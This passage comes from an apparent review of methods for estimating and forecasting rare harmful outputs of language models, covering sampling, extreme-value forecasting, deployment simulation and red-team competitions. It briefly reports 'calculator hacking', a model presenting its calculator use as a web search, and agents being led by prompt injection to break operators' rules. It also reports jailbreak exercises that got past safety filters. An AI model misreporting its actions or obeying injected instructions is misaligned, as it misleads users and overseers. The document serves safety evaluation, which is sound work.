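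Their other two methods used activation extrapolation. The researchers recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on ordinary inputs, fitted a probability distribution to them, and calculated how often that distribution would produce the rare output, without searching for inputs that cause it. In the better of the two methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, they split each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and paired every first part with every second part. With n recorded activations, this gives n² artificial ones, so 65,536 runs would give about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of these that would lead to the target token. The simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

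Both importance-sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving every token the same estimate, which Wu and Hilton used to represent direct sampling.

They still see a reason to pursue activation extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find examples of the failure and so is at least as hard as searching for inputs that cause it. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate the output's probability as zero. But the probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. A model might similarly fail only on inputs that no search could find. To estimate the probability of such a failure, activation extrapolation would need a sound way to model how the failure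 arises, which existing methods have done only for very simple events.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both approaches on the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Its two parts are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, so pairing them freely can create combinations the model would seldom produce.

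They also criticise how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Many of the raw estimates were zero, where the scoring formula is undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, leaving out each token in turn to avoid overfitting. An evaluator estimating the probability of a real rare failure would not know any true probabilities, so they could not make this adjustment.

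Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to activations. An activation's score is the model's score for the target token minus its highest score for any other token, and the failure threshold is zero. The method fits a distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce and draws a population from it. It discards the activations with the lowest scores, replaces them with copies of the rest, and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the current threshold. Repeating these steps gradually raises the population's scores towards zero. Because activations are continuous, the method can move in small steps, which is difficult with text.

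This method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition for all three models on a measure that treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but the ranking reversed under measures that penalise underestimates heavily. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered from token to token. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text a user could type, and more computing will not fix this. Parulekar and Liu describe the method's results as diagnostic evidence, not certification, and say that nobody has tested whether it works on modern, much larger models.

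The benchmark becomes unreliable at its lowest rates. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its "true" probability has a typical error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu found this error small compared with the estimators' own errors, but testing more accurate estimators would require a more accurate benchmark.

### Rare answers to a fixed request

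Evaluators concerned with misuse often want to know the elicitation probability of one particular request. Angell and colleagues developed their importance-sampling method to estimate this, and used it to produce their estimates for reworded requests. The method uses a research copy of the model with weaker safeguards as the proposal. They chose the copy's settings using a tenth of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, then applied them to all 313.

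The researchers drew 1,000 answers to each request from the copy and compared the resulting estimates with those from 10,000 answers by the original model. The estimates generally agreed for all five small open models. Importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked on 20 leading but harmless requests for each of two other faults, flattery and invented facts. Its advantage over direct sampling was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

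These comparisons check the method only down to about one in 10,000, because a sample of 10,000 answers can't measure anything much rarer. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. Even at one in 1,000, the direct estimate is based on about ten harmful answers, and its 95% interval runs from roughly one in 2,100 to one in 540. Their estimate of one in 8 million for a request about xenophobia is therefore an extrapolation. The method may be accurate at such rates, but their experiment couldn't test that.

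Yang and colleagues tested a newer form of importance sampling on much rarer events, again using a modified research copy of the model. The more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, all had reliable reference probabilities obtained by other means. In one of the three groups, where events depended on particular tokens appearing in the output, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling at probabilities below one in 10 million. This figure includes the computing needed to prepare the copy.

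After preparing the copy, Yang and colleagues needed only 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, but the estimates were still rough. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average. That is enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not from one in 100 million. The larger of their two models had about 2.6 billion parameters, and they explain that repeatedly checking hundreds of estimates on anything bigger took too much computation.

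They also compared their method with the one in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which repeatedly alters parts of an answer and tends to keep changes that raise its score. That method never reached events whose verified probabilities were below about one in 100,000.

#### Splitting an answer as the model writes it

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from physics simulations that does not use a modified copy of the model. The method starts many answers to the same request and pauses them at regular intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become harmful, then copies some and drops others so that each group has about the same number. Each answer carries a weight, and copying or dropping answers does not change their group's total weight. The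 estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers at the end.

Because every word comes from the original model, the estimate is correct on average however the evaluator forms the groups. But poor groups can make the method less efficient than direct sampling. Liu and colleagues asked a model with 33 million parameters to continue a children's story and estimated how often the continuation was toxic. Grouping unfinished stories by how toxic they already were was only 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, since the first few words reveal little about the ending. Grouping them by the model's internal activations at first and by toxicity later was about twice as efficient.

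The average estimates from the best versions were within about 4% of the reference rate of one in 80,000. This agreement is limited evidence of accuracy because the reference rate had a typical error of about 28%. It was based on only about 13 toxic stories out of about a million. Individual estimates also varied by more than the rate itself.

Liu and colleagues then compared their method with Angell and colleagues' on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples for each estimate. The table shows the average of five runs, and the reference comes from 10,000 direct samples.

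| Type of request | Reference rate | Angell and colleagues' method | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

The newer method was closer in every row, but five runs is a small number and these failures are not very rare. A sample of 1,024 ordinary answers would contain about 27 harmful ones in the first row and 39 in the second, so direct sampling would have worked there too. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well the methods estimate rates of one in a million.

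The newer method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. In another experiment with the small story model, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that the true rate rose from about 0.004% to 0.029%. From the old samples, Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because its proposal had concentrated on the original, narrower kind of failure. The best versions of the newer method were within about 2% of the true rate. Developers do revise their definitions of harm, and reusing old samples would save them from repeating the test.

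#### Extending a trend from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), also use a copy of the model with weaker safeguards, but they do not reweight its answers. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, blends the two models' scores for each next token in varying proportions to create a series of intermediate models between the copy (α = 0) and the original (α = 1). They measure how often the intermediate models comply with a harmful request and extend the trend to estimate the original's rate.

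They observed that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. Suppose the intermediate models comply 10% of the time at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8. The rate falls tenfold with each step, so an evaluator who has never seen the original model (α = 1) comply could estimate its rate at 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

Logit Path Extrapolation was tested on Qwen 3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using HarmBench requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. Some of these requests produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts, and others produced none. Logit Path Extrapolation separated the two groups as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers.

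The result measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurate its probabilities are. An estimator that made every probability 100 times too low would get the same score, because the order of the requests would not change. The order may be enough to choose which requests to examine further, but not to decide whether a failure rate is acceptable.

Pernice and Aranguri's method also beat importance sampling in this test, but their version of importance sampling used the less safe copy unmodified. Angell and colleagues had tuned their proposal to stay closer to the original model, so the comparison doesn't show that the new method would beat theirs. Pernice and Aranguri add that the straight-line trend is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere. If the line bent downwards close to the original model, the estimate would be too high, and if it flattened out, the estimate would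 be too low.

### Estimates from queries alone

Most of these methods require the model's weights or its token probabilities, which outsiders seldom have for commercial models. Kim and colleagues' method requires only sending requests and checking the answers. They turned school mathematics problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, each giving about 100,000 versions. They then used importance sampling to concentrate on the versions a model was most likely to get wrong.

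This works because the mistakes cluster. On one template, 81% of the failures by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved a single value, an area of 35. Uniform sampling there needed 156 times as many model runs as this method for an equally precise estimate. Gains elsewhere were often much smaller, such as about 4 to 16 times for a Qwen model on another template, depending on how many answers the researchers combined by majority vote. Combining more answers filters out random mistakes and leaves the systematic ones, which are easier to target.

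Kim and colleagues mostly measured failure rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, higher than the 0.001% implied by the 99.999% accuracy in their paper's title. They left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to check the results. Their method also uses the failures it has already found to choose where to sample next, so if the first samples contain none, it continues to sample uniformly.

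RareTrap also works through queries alone. Eshra and colleagues tested it on ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, runaway or repetitive output was so common that the first 200 prompts were enough to measure it. In four other cases, they compared RareTrap with direct sampling, and RareTrap's average over five runs always fell within the direct estimate's 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these checks cover.

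The prompts were strings of tokens generated from random numbers, very unlike normal requests, so the results do not show how often users would see such output. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The blocked share had fallen to about 30% by the fourth level of splitting, because RareTrap had kept prompts that led to long responses, and blocked prompts get no response. The two commercial models also gave partly random answers, whereas the method defines its probability for a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

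### What each method requires

Some methods estimate how often a model's randomly sampled answers to a fixed request are harmful. Others estimate how often a request drawn from a fixed distribution causes a failure.

| Study | What varies | Access required | Failure tested | Rarest rate tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Requests | Weights | One chosen next token | 1 in a billion |
| Parulekar and Liu | Requests | Weights | One chosen next token | 1 in a billion |
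| Kim and colleagues | Requests | Queries | Wrong answers in school mathematics | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Eshra and colleagues | Requests | Queries | Very long or repetitive output | About 1 in 4,000 |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers | Weights | Harmful answers, flattery, invented facts | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers | Weights | Events with known probabilities, such as particular tokens | 1 in a billion |
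| Liu and colleagues | Answers | Weights | Toxic stories, harmful answers | About 1 in 80,000 |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Answers | Token scores from the model and a less safe copy | Compliance with harmful requests | About 1 in 100,000 |

The studies that estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion used events that a computer can check exactly or for which the researchers had a reliable reference. The studies of harmful answers estimated only much higher probabilities. The two methods that need only queries were not tested on harmful answers.

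Developers could use any of these methods on their own models, and many already have versions that refuse less. An outside evaluator with what Charnock and colleagues call AL2 access could see the probabilities a model gives to words. That might be enough for basic importance sampling or Logit Path Extrapolation if the developer also supplied a less safe version of the model. Methods that use activations would require deeper access, AL3.

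### Severe misuse of frontier models

None of these studies estimated the probability of severe misuse of a frontier model. The only tests on frontier models measured the length of their output. The tests of harmful answers used much smaller models and general-purpose sets of harmful requests, and mostly measured whether the model complied, not whether its help would have worked.

A copy of the model with weaker safeguards complies more often but is no more skilled. If success were rare only because the original refused, the copy would succeed often, and evaluators could use its results to estimate how rarely the original would succeed. If success were rare because the original lacked skill, the copy would fail almost as often. Importance sampling would then save very little, and Logit Path Extrapolation would have no higher rate from which to extend a trend. These methods are therefore better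 suited to rare failures of safeguards than to rare successes at difficult tasks.

Long tasks are also difficult to test. Angell and colleagues explain how their method could extend to models that reason at length and to conversations with several turns, but they did not test this. Over the vast number of tokens in a run like GPT-6 Astra's 29-hour attack on a web browser, small differences between the model and its copy could make the weights useless. Splitting might work better, because an attack has intermediate stages that could serve as thresholds, but each level would still require many runs of several hours.

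The grader also limits how small a probability these methods can measure. The methods estimate how often the grader would label an answer harmful, including when the label is wrong. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, an accurate estimate can't fall much below one in 10,000, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Kim and colleagues could avoid this problem because a mathematics problem has a known answer, and Wu and Hilton could avoid it because a computer can check a single token. Measuring a rate of one in a million for biological or chemical advice, on which even experts disagree, would require a grader far more reliable than any these studies used.

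An evaluator would also struggle to confirm that an estimate was right. Every study in the table checked its method against direct sampling or some other reliable reference. For a failure that happens once in a billion answers, checking by direct sampling would require several billion answers from the frontier model. An evaluator could test the method on more common failures and assume that it works equally well on rare ones, but results so far suggest that this assumption may not hold. In Wu and Hilton's benchmark, importance sampling failed most often on the rarest tokens, usually by returning zero, which would look safest to a developer.

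## Forecasting failures at deployment scale

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a method that uses a small sample of requests to forecast how dangerous the worst request will be after release. The method can work even if no tested request has produced a failure, because it uses each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the request produces a harmful output. Two requests that a model refuses in every test may have elicitation probabilities as different as one in a thousand and one in a billion.

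As an evaluator tests more requests, the highest elicitation probability found so far tends to rise. Jones and colleagues observed that it often rises in a regular pattern, which they extend to numbers of requests too large to test. They compare this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

### From a small sample to the worst of many requests

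The evaluator starts with m requests from the same source as the n requests expected after release.

1. Measure each request's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model gives to words.
2. Convert each probability to an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all requests would score above each one. This share is the survival function, S(ψ). For the highest of 1,000 scores, it is about one in 1,000.
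4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S(ψ) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one request in n would exceed.

At that score, which the paper calls Q_ψ(n), the survival function equals 1/n. Substituting this into the equation of the line gives

Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Here a is the slope of the line, which is negative because fewer requests reach higher scores, and b is its intercept. (The paper prints b with the opposite sign, which does not follow from its previous line.) The last step is to turn the score back into a probability:

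Q_p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n)))

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves, from 8 to 4, as the number of requests rises tenfold. If the scores stay on a straight line, the exponent halves again with every further tenfold increase. The worst request in 10,000 should therefore have a probability of about 10⁻², or 1%, and the worst in 100,000 about 10%. An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen no failures.

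### Why the line might be straight

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest or smallest of many observations. Its main result is that, under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent observations follows one of only three kinds of distribution, after suitable rescaling. This resembles the better-known result that the average of many independent observations usually follows a bell curve, whatever distribution the observations come from.

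One of the three is the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, each fixed increase in the score threshold divides the share of requests that reach it by the same factor. If raising the threshold by half a point cuts the share from one in 100 to one in 1,000, raising it by another half point cuts the share to one in 10,000. The logarithm of the share therefore falls in a straight line as the threshold rises.

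The theory does not establish that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel distribution rather than one of the other two. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Searching more requests for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar line. They offer this as intuition, and the evidence for the line comes mainly from their experiments.

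Even if the Gumbel distribution is the right one, the line may bend over the range that matters. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the direction of the forecast's error depends on how the line bends. The forecast tends to be too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, as they do for a bell curve, and too low, which is more dangerous, if they become rare more slowly.

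### Three quantities to forecast

Jones and colleagues use the extended line to forecast three measures of risk.

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n requests. The forecast is Q_p(n), which in the example above is 10% for 100,000 requests.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The evaluator finds the number of requests n′ at which Q_p(n′) equals the threshold, and the forecast is 1/n′. In the example, one request in 100,000 has an elicitation probability above 10%.
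- **Aggregate risk** is, as before, the chance of at least one failure among the n requests. The evaluator simulates n elicitation probabilities, taking most from the measured sample and the highest from the line, and combines them with the formula given earlier.

Behaviour frequency matters most for an attacker who wants a request that reliably elicits the behaviour. Aggregate risk also includes failures from the many requests that almost never elicit it.

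### Results on dangerous chemical and biological information

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on misuse with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusals wrote 100,000 requests about each substance, and the researchers removed any that already contained the key word of the answer. In most experiments, they measured how likely a model was to reply with one specific harmful sentence. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, which had not yet been trained as an assistant.

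For worst-query risk, they divided the requests into small evaluation sets (100 to 1,000 requests) and large simulated deployments (10,000 to 90,000), then compared each forecast with the true worst request in the simulated deployment. They also compared their method with a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores, and so predicts the extremes from typical requests.

The table gives the average error on a logarithmic scale, where 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low. The factors in brackets express the same errors as multiples.

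| Forecast | Error using the ten highest scores | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (about 50 times) | 2.4 (about 240 times) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 (about 6 times) | 3.7 (about 4,500 times) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (about 20 times) | 2.5 (about 330 times) |

The method clearly beat the baseline, but its average error was still large, at a factor of 50, and individual errors varied widely. About 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Larger samples improved accuracy, and 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten when the method used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000.

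The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so theirs leans towards caution. But even the exact value of Q_p(n) would be lower than the actual worst case about 63% of the time, since each of the n requests has a one in n chance of exceeding it. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of the method's caution to how it plots the ten scores, which makes the forecast rise too steeply on average.

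Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment closer to real use. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. The average log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst future request would be no worse than the worst one tested gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of about 3. When the highest probability was below 50% in the sample but above 50% in the simulated deployment, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

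This result is better partly because the task was easier. The simulated deployments had at most 10,000 requests, and the elicitation probabilities were high enough to measure by sampling. If a request produces no failures in 100 answers, its estimated probability is zero and it has no usable score. For a model that refuses much more reliably, an evaluator would need far more samples or one of the estimation methods in the previous section that take less compute.

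The forecasts can also help testers decide how to spend a fixed budget. In one experiment, testers could have a cheap model write many requests or an expensive model write fewer, better ones. Following the forecast led to the option that would find the more dangerous request 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

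### When the forecast can fail

The forecast assumes that future requests will come from the same source as the sample. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they varied only the number of requests and not their content, but they hope that past requests or a small trial release will often be representative. Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts from unrepresentative samples, using a harmless substitute for misuse in which a model must keep a password secret. When the sample contained only the mildest attempts to extract the password and the deployment included stronger ones, the forecast's squared error more than quadrupled. They also proved that even a very small difference between the sample and real requests can cause an arbitrarily large error if the deployment is big enough.

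Attackers are especially likely to break this assumption because they learn from refusals and change their requests. Jones and colleagues also concede this, describing the adversaries in their misuse experiments as "non-adaptive". Ten thousand attempts by someone who improves after each one could be much more dangerous than the same number of independent requests from a fixed source, and the forecast cannot account for the difference.

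The sample may also be too small to include the most dangerous kind of request. Suppose one request in 10,000 is of a kind the model handles unusually badly. A sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 90,000 would contain about nine. The line would then describe only the ordinary requests, however well it fitted them. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation sets may miss the extreme tail, and that a line based on only ten scores is sensitive to which requests happen to be sampled.

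Schwarzer and Niekum found this kind of error on real requests. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven open models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 messages was about 60 times too low for the worst of another 2,050. An offensive first word is a minor failure, and the models were much smaller than frontier models. But the result is a serious warning, because the earlier forecasts had tended to overestimate the risk when a single model wrote all the requests from one set of instructions. Real requests are more varied, so a small sample is more likely to leave out a dangerous kind.

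Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned small models so that the highest scores fell closer to a straight line. On the toxic messages, this improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets and cut the total squared error to about a third. They caution that a model trained to lower its risk scores might do so without becoming safer, so developers should also check it with measurements not used in training.

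The forecast also depends on whether the measured output represents real harm. Jones and colleagues accept that the probability of one specific sentence may not reflect the probability that a model gives useful instructions, since it can give the same information in many other words. Their target sentences also contained only a basic fact or two. The experiments are therefore much better evidence of how refusal failures grow with scale than of how often users would get serious help.

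Finally, nobody knows how far the line can safely extend. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the samples. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of requests with only "slightly more extrapolation", but going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold increase, over which a small bend in the line could cause a much larger error. They suggest that developers could keep measuring the highest elicitation probabilities after release and update the forecast, which would shorten the extrapolation and reveal changes in what users ask. This would help less with harms so severe that even one failure is unacceptable.

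### Forecasting from better estimates of each request

Angell and colleagues later made forecasts for unseen requests using their importance-sampling estimates of elicitation probability. These estimates cover any answer that a grader considers harmful, so they avoid the need to choose one harmful sentence in advance. Let F(τ) be the share of requests whose elicitation probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is then

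1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of the tested requests exceed the threshold, for example, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new requests will.

To test this, they took 7,725 reworded versions of the StrongREJECT requests, used a random 30% to estimate F, and predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions closely matched the results at a range of thresholds. But the test was fairly easy. The second group was only a little over twice the size of the first, and because there were 25 versions of each request, nearly every request in the second group had a reworded version in the first. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but provides little evidence about new subjects.

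Their forecast also takes F directly from the sample, without fitting a line. If no tested request exceeds a threshold, the predicted chance that a future one will is therefore zero. Jones and colleagues' line is meant to estimate the chance in such cases. Angell and colleagues suggest that their own estimates could improve the line, but they did not test the combination.

### Replaying real conversations

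OpenAI's deployment simulation addresses the problem of unrepresentative requests by having a new model reply to real conversations that users had with an older one. The forecast failure rate for the new model is the share of its replies that a grader counts as failures. Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including producing forbidden content and deceiving users about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the results from real use.

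The forecasts were much closer than those for worst-query risk, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. But they predicted an easier quantity, the average rate of failures common enough to count. When a rate changed by at least 1.5 times between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. On the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI's Challenging Prompts also cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the Challenging Prompts were right 54% of the time.

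The simulation compared less well with a simple baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the baseline for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

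The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the real software, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its simulated software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

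Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method with public data. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat dataset instead of recent private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so they matched current use poorly, but they still gave a rough idea of which failures were common.

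The simulation has two important limitations for severe misuse. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, requests through OpenAI's programming interface, and users who had not let the company use their data. Someone planning serious harm could easily fall into one of these groups. The simulation is also less precise for very rare failures, as Eshra and colleagues point out. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below the limit of one in 200,000 mentioned earlier would still occur almost 5,000 times daily.

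Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could use a form of importance sampling to look for rarer failures, but add that this would not be enough if a new model's abilities led to dangers that old conversations do not bring out. For instance, if a model can carry out cyberattacks that its predecessor could not, people may send it requests that nobody had reason to send before.

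## Searching for failures adversarially

Evaluators can also test a model as a determined attacker would, by learning from each refusal. In adversarial search, they choose each new attempt to make the model more likely to fail, instead of drawing attempts from a fixed distribution.

People in AI usually call an adversarial search for failures red teaming. The name goes back to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025).

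### What a search can find

Suppose again that a model gives a dangerous answer to exactly one of a million possible requests. A small random sample would almost certainly miss it. If each answer revealed which half of the remaining requests contained the dangerous one, a searcher would need only about 20 attempts, because halving a million 20 times leaves roughly one. Real answers reveal far less, and a flat refusal may reveal nothing. A searcher who learns nothing from refusals does no better than random sampling.

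A search can find a failure region that is far too small for sampling to find, but it does not measure the region's size. The searcher in this example would succeed once in 20 attempts, a rate of 5%, although only one request in a million is dangerous. A much larger failure region could have produced a similar result.

### Experts, automated attackers and the public

Developers use small groups of experts when they need skill or secrecy. Gray Swan, a security startup that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, runs private contests for vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements. Kahn reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) that some of these contests use models without safeguards, which the company keeps off its public platform.

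An expert team can also compare developers' safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four frontier models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

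In automated search, a model writes the attempts. OpenAI built a model called GPT-Red to attack its own models and used it to make GPT-5.6 harder to hijack. The company considers GPT-Red too effective to release, according to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026). Automated search needs few staff, so its scale depends mainly on computing power. It also gives developers failures they can use to train the next model.

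Bounties pay outsiders to find a defined kind of failure and can stay open for months or years. Anthropic runs a standing bounty for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work across many forbidden requests. Anthropic also uses it to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks, and to give people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public. OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme in July 2026 and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants must pass a selection process and sign a confidentiality agreement.

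Public competitions are open to far more people but last only days or weeks. They can attract skilled people a developer would not have thought to hire. The best performer in Gray Swan's original contest, which began in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne.

### Results from large public exercises

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two exercises in which outsiders tried to get past filters meant to block content about chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. Two later competitions tested whether people could make AI agents break their operators' rules or act against their users. The reports on them are *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues.

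| Exercise | Participants | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty on prototype filters | 183 | Over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | Four people passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Agent competition, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts on 22 models | Over 62,000 successes |
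| Agent competition reported in 2026 | 464 | About 272,000 attempts on 13 models | 8,648 successes |

In the bounty, a participant could earn up to $15,000 by using a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody managed it in two months. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built an improved version and invited the public to spend a week trying to jailbreak it into answering eight questions about chemical weapons.

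Nobody passed all eight levels of Anthropic's demonstration in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. If Anthropic had closed it after five days, it would have reported a failed search even though people could break the system. The successes may have come late partly because Anthropic didn't announce cash prizes until the third day.

The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In ordinary use, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness it found.

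The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of the submissions for one question, though Anthropic calculated that a rerun would have changed only 0.26% of results. Grading errors can do more damage in a search than in a fixed test, because a wrong grade can lead a tester to abandon an approach that was working.

The agent competitions produced thousands of successes, and in 2025 every model broke its rules on every kind of behaviour the organisers targeted. But the success rates are hard to interpret because they depend on what is counted. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the 2025 competition, while the average rate in the paper is 12.7% because it counts user sessions instead of attempts. In the 2026 competition, participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, so successes made up 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

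The rates also depend on who took part and when. Dziemian and colleagues found success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. In the 2025 competition, OpenAI's o3 was added late, which may have raised its rate because participants had already practised on other models.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to a single attack, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. Participants could see the agent's conversation before they attacked, which a real attacker usually cannot. But the limit applies only to attackers of similar skill, and the participants had not run out of failures to find, since successes continued at a roughly constant rate until the end.

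Gray Swan began a larger competition in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes compared with $40,000 for the one that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack frontier models, because testing agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The company's community still has about 15,000 members, but only because Gray Swan works to keep them engaged. If participants find fewer failures in a future competition, the models may have improved, or the best attackers may have stayed away.

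### Covering many areas or probing a few

The exercises differed greatly in how widely they searched. Participants made an average of about 1,900 attempts on each combination of model and scenario in the 2025 agent competition, and roughly 500 in the 2026 one. Anthropic's demonstration had only one system and eight questions, with an average of more than 37,000 chats per question.

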